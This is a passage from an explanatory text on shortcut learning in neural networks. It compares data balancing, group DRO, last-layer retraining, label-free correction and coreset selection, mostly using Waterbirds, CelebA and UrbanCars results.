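and the acceleration comes from the force. When the model could use only two positions, a weighted sum of its internal values matched the force with an R² of 0.999. With 100 positions this fell to about 0.9, and the internal values instead matched the size and shape of the planet's ellipse, with an R² of 0.998. The model with 100 positions also made smaller prediction errors, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the one that represented the force less well.

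Liu and colleagues read the force from the network's internal values but did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether the two-position model would pass it. The probe is also hard to use where nobody knows the correct rule, because it compares a model with an existing theory.

### Changing the data

The most thorough correction changes which cases enter the dataset, as Jia and colleagues did when they chose reactions at random. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different versions of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracies in the table show what such a design can achieve.

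| Training images | Test on ordinary backgrounds | Test on plain grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Removing the backgrounds from the training images helped much less than mixing them evenly. A network trained only on grey backgrounds has no examples from which to learn that land and water are irrelevant. If designers can vary a shortcut independently of the label, doing so is better than deleting it.

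When researchers can't collect new cases, they can discard existing ones until the groups are equal in size. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so a balanced set contains only 224 of the 4,795. Training on a balanced subset still gave 89.1% accuracy on the worst-performing group.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) is the method from the earlier experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA that minimises the worst group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues choose the network's weights θ to achieve

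minimum over θ of [ maximum over groups g of L_g(θ) ],

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on the training examples in group g. Suppose a common group supplies 95% of the examples. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on that group and 2.0 on the rare one, while model B has 0.25 and 0.4. Model A has the lower average loss, 0.195 compared with 0.258, but group DRO prefers model B because its worst loss is 0.4.

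The average loss can't exceed the maximum group loss, however the proportions of these groups change. This limit protects against a shift in the proportions of the named groups, but not against a new kind of case.

In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. Networks also tend to be less accurate on new images than on training images from small groups. In one Waterbirds network, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tune. This term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 images as for a group of 3,498.

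Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, with settings that kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly. The method needs a group label for every training image.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that all their networks recognised birds well against a plain background, even the one trained only on images where the background matched the bird. They concluded that the networks had learned about both birds and backgrounds, and that the last layer gave the backgrounds too much weight.

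Their method replaces only the network's last layer, training a new one on a small set of images in which the groups are equal in size. They took this set from the validation images, trained the layer ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% for hair colour in CelebA. Because only one layer changes, the method takes minutes even on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

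Retraining the last layer can only reuse what the network has already learned. In the images that joined a digit to a car or truck, a new last layer could classify the images accurately by vehicle if the digit had matched the label in 99% of training images, but not if it had matched in all of them. The method also had a limited effect on texture bias. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on images with altered textures raised its share of shape answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

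*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) argues against relying on corrections after training. One example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place. Biderman and colleagues prefer to watch for a bias as it forms and change the data during training. Their criticism applies to corrections that only hide a bias in the output. The Waterbirds results show that a late correction can work well when the network has already learned the intended feature, but developers need balanced data to find out whether it has.

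### Correction without group labels

Several methods try to find the conflicting examples automatically. *Just Train Twice* trains one network, treats its mistakes as likely conflicts, and gives those examples more weight when training a second. The second network reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. But the method uses group labels in the validation set to choose its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods of this kind do the same.

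*Invariant risk minimisation* uses differences between environments instead. It trains a model to use features for which the same final classifier works in every environment. If the background matches the label in 95% of images from one place and 70% from another, it should change the log-odds by about 2.9 in the first and 0.85 in the second, so no single weight suits both. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains, the method doesn't need the shortcut to be labelled or to be easier to learn than the intended feature. But it fails if the shortcut is linked to the label equally strongly in every environment.

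Delzer and Bender tested several methods with either true group labels or labels generated automatically by Spectral Relevance Analysis. This tool makes a heatmap of what influenced each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. It had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, the cases where people most need help.

In one comparison, the most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which needs no group labels. A program makes a small change to an image that flips the network's answer. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If only the shortcut has changed, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. The method can therefore create examples in which the shortcut and the class disagree, even when the original dataset contains none.

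This result is promising but needs independent confirmation, because Bender helped develop the winning method. The comparison also applied group DRO to networks that were already biased, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. The method also relies on the teacher's knowledge instead of labels, so the teacher must be able to recognise a change that should not matter.

### When "informative" examples make matters worse

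Developers often train on a selected part of a dataset to save computation. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects shortcuts in ten datasets. One common score for selecting examples measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label, so a high score means a hard example.

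The strength of a shortcut can be measured by P(a | y) ÷ P(a), the share of class y with feature a divided by the share of all examples with it. If half the images show water but 95% of waterbird images do, the ratio is 1.9. A ratio of 1 means the feature and the class are not linked. In a dataset of city and country cars, the ratio was 1.92 for a random tenth of the images, 2.0 for the easiest tenth and 1.54 for the hardest, because images that contradict a shortcut tend to be hard.

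A weaker link did not reliably give a better model. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 40% of the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 74.6% with the hardest images, 58.2% with random ones and 30.2% with the easiest. For hair colour in CelebA, the order was reversed, with 38.3% for the hardest, 58.9% for random and 79.0% for the easiest. Hard examples include mislabelled and very unusual images as well as useful exceptions. In small subsets with balanced groups, choosing the hardest examples within each group did no better than choosing at random, and often did worse.

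Fazla and Hashemi argue that a single difficulty score mixes two kinds of difficulty, since it can rate both a common bird on an unusual background and an unusual bird on a common background as hard. Their method trains two networks. The first concentrates on the examples it learns fastest, so it should learn mainly the shortcut. The second starts from the first network's predictions and has to learn what those predictions don't explain. Each image then gets a separate score from each network, based on the image's average loss during training, which also indicates how much that network has to memorise the image.

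The method first selects images that the shortcut does not explain, then uses the second score to choose the rest. Fazla and Hashemi tested it on Waterbirds and two other datasets with misleading backgrounds, using 10% of the images in each. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Images selected | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Easiest by the usual score | 39.9% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
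| Hardest by the usual score | 88.1% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Balanced, using group labels | 92.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's method | 91.9% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Choosing hard images helped greatly on Waterbirds but did much worse than random selection on the other two datasets. Its results on MetaShift also varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. The two-network method did well on all three datasets without group labels, but it depends on networks learning the shortcut first. If the intended feature were easier to learn, the first network would learn that instead, and the method would select the wrong images. The researchers also chose datasets whose shortcuts they already knew, so these results don't show how the method handles an undiscovered shortcut.

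The next table compares the main methods on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi's result comes from their own study, and the others come from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Group labels used | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Balanced subset | Training and validation | 89.1% | Not reported |
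| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's method | None | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because standard training scored 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' study and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's, where the two classes had equal weight. The gap between standard training and the best corrections is large in all three.

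### Changing the network's preference

Developers can also try to change which features a network prefers, for instance by changing its activation functions. Teney and colleagues learned these functions through a search, which can use deliberately different training and validation examples to imitate a distribution shift. This helps only if the developers know which shift to imitate.

Changing the optimiser is simpler but may not be enough. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, switching from SGD to Adam helped far less than retraining the last layer on balanced data.

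Gangavarapu and colleagues change the preference by repeating examples in the training data that a small model learns late. The method needs no group labels, and it is less risky than training on hard examples alone because it keeps the easy ones. But they tested it on mathematics problems, so their results don't show whether it weakens a shortcut.

### Which correlations should go?

Most of these methods address one named shortcut that takes only a few distinct values. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) points out that they don't carry over directly to predicting a quantity, such as a person's age, because there is no short list of groups to balance.

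Data can also contain several shortcuts, and removing one can strengthen another. Suppose a linear model is trained on an example with two shortcuts that each have the value 2, an intended feature with the value 1, and a target of 9. Gradient descent from zero gives weights of (2, 2, 1), so the shortcuts contribute 4 each and the intended feature contributes 1. If a designer removes the first shortcut, the weights become (3.6, 1.8). The remaining shortcut's contribution rises from 4 to 7.2, while the intended feature's rises only from 1 to 1.8.

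Li and colleagues described this problem in 2023 as a "whac-a-mole dilemma" and built the UrbanCars dataset to study it. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained networks on a random 40% of three versions of UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy was 44.8% when only the background was misleading, 52.0% when only a nearby object was, and 16.8% when both were. Balancing the groups raised accuracy in the last case to 50.4%, but this required labels for both shortcuts.

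Even with a perfect method, someone would have to decide which links to remove. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reducing a network's reliance on backgrounds slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs, because backgrounds help to identify objects there. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. If birds and backgrounds occur together as often in use as they did in training, the corrected network makes about three times as many mistakes as the original.

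The right choice therefore depends on what the model is for. A model for a camera that watches one lake can reasonably use the water as evidence, while an app for identifying birds anywhere should rely on the bird. A hospital may want a model for its own patients to use the local rate of pneumonia, but that rate would mislead doctors at a hospital where the disease is much rarer.
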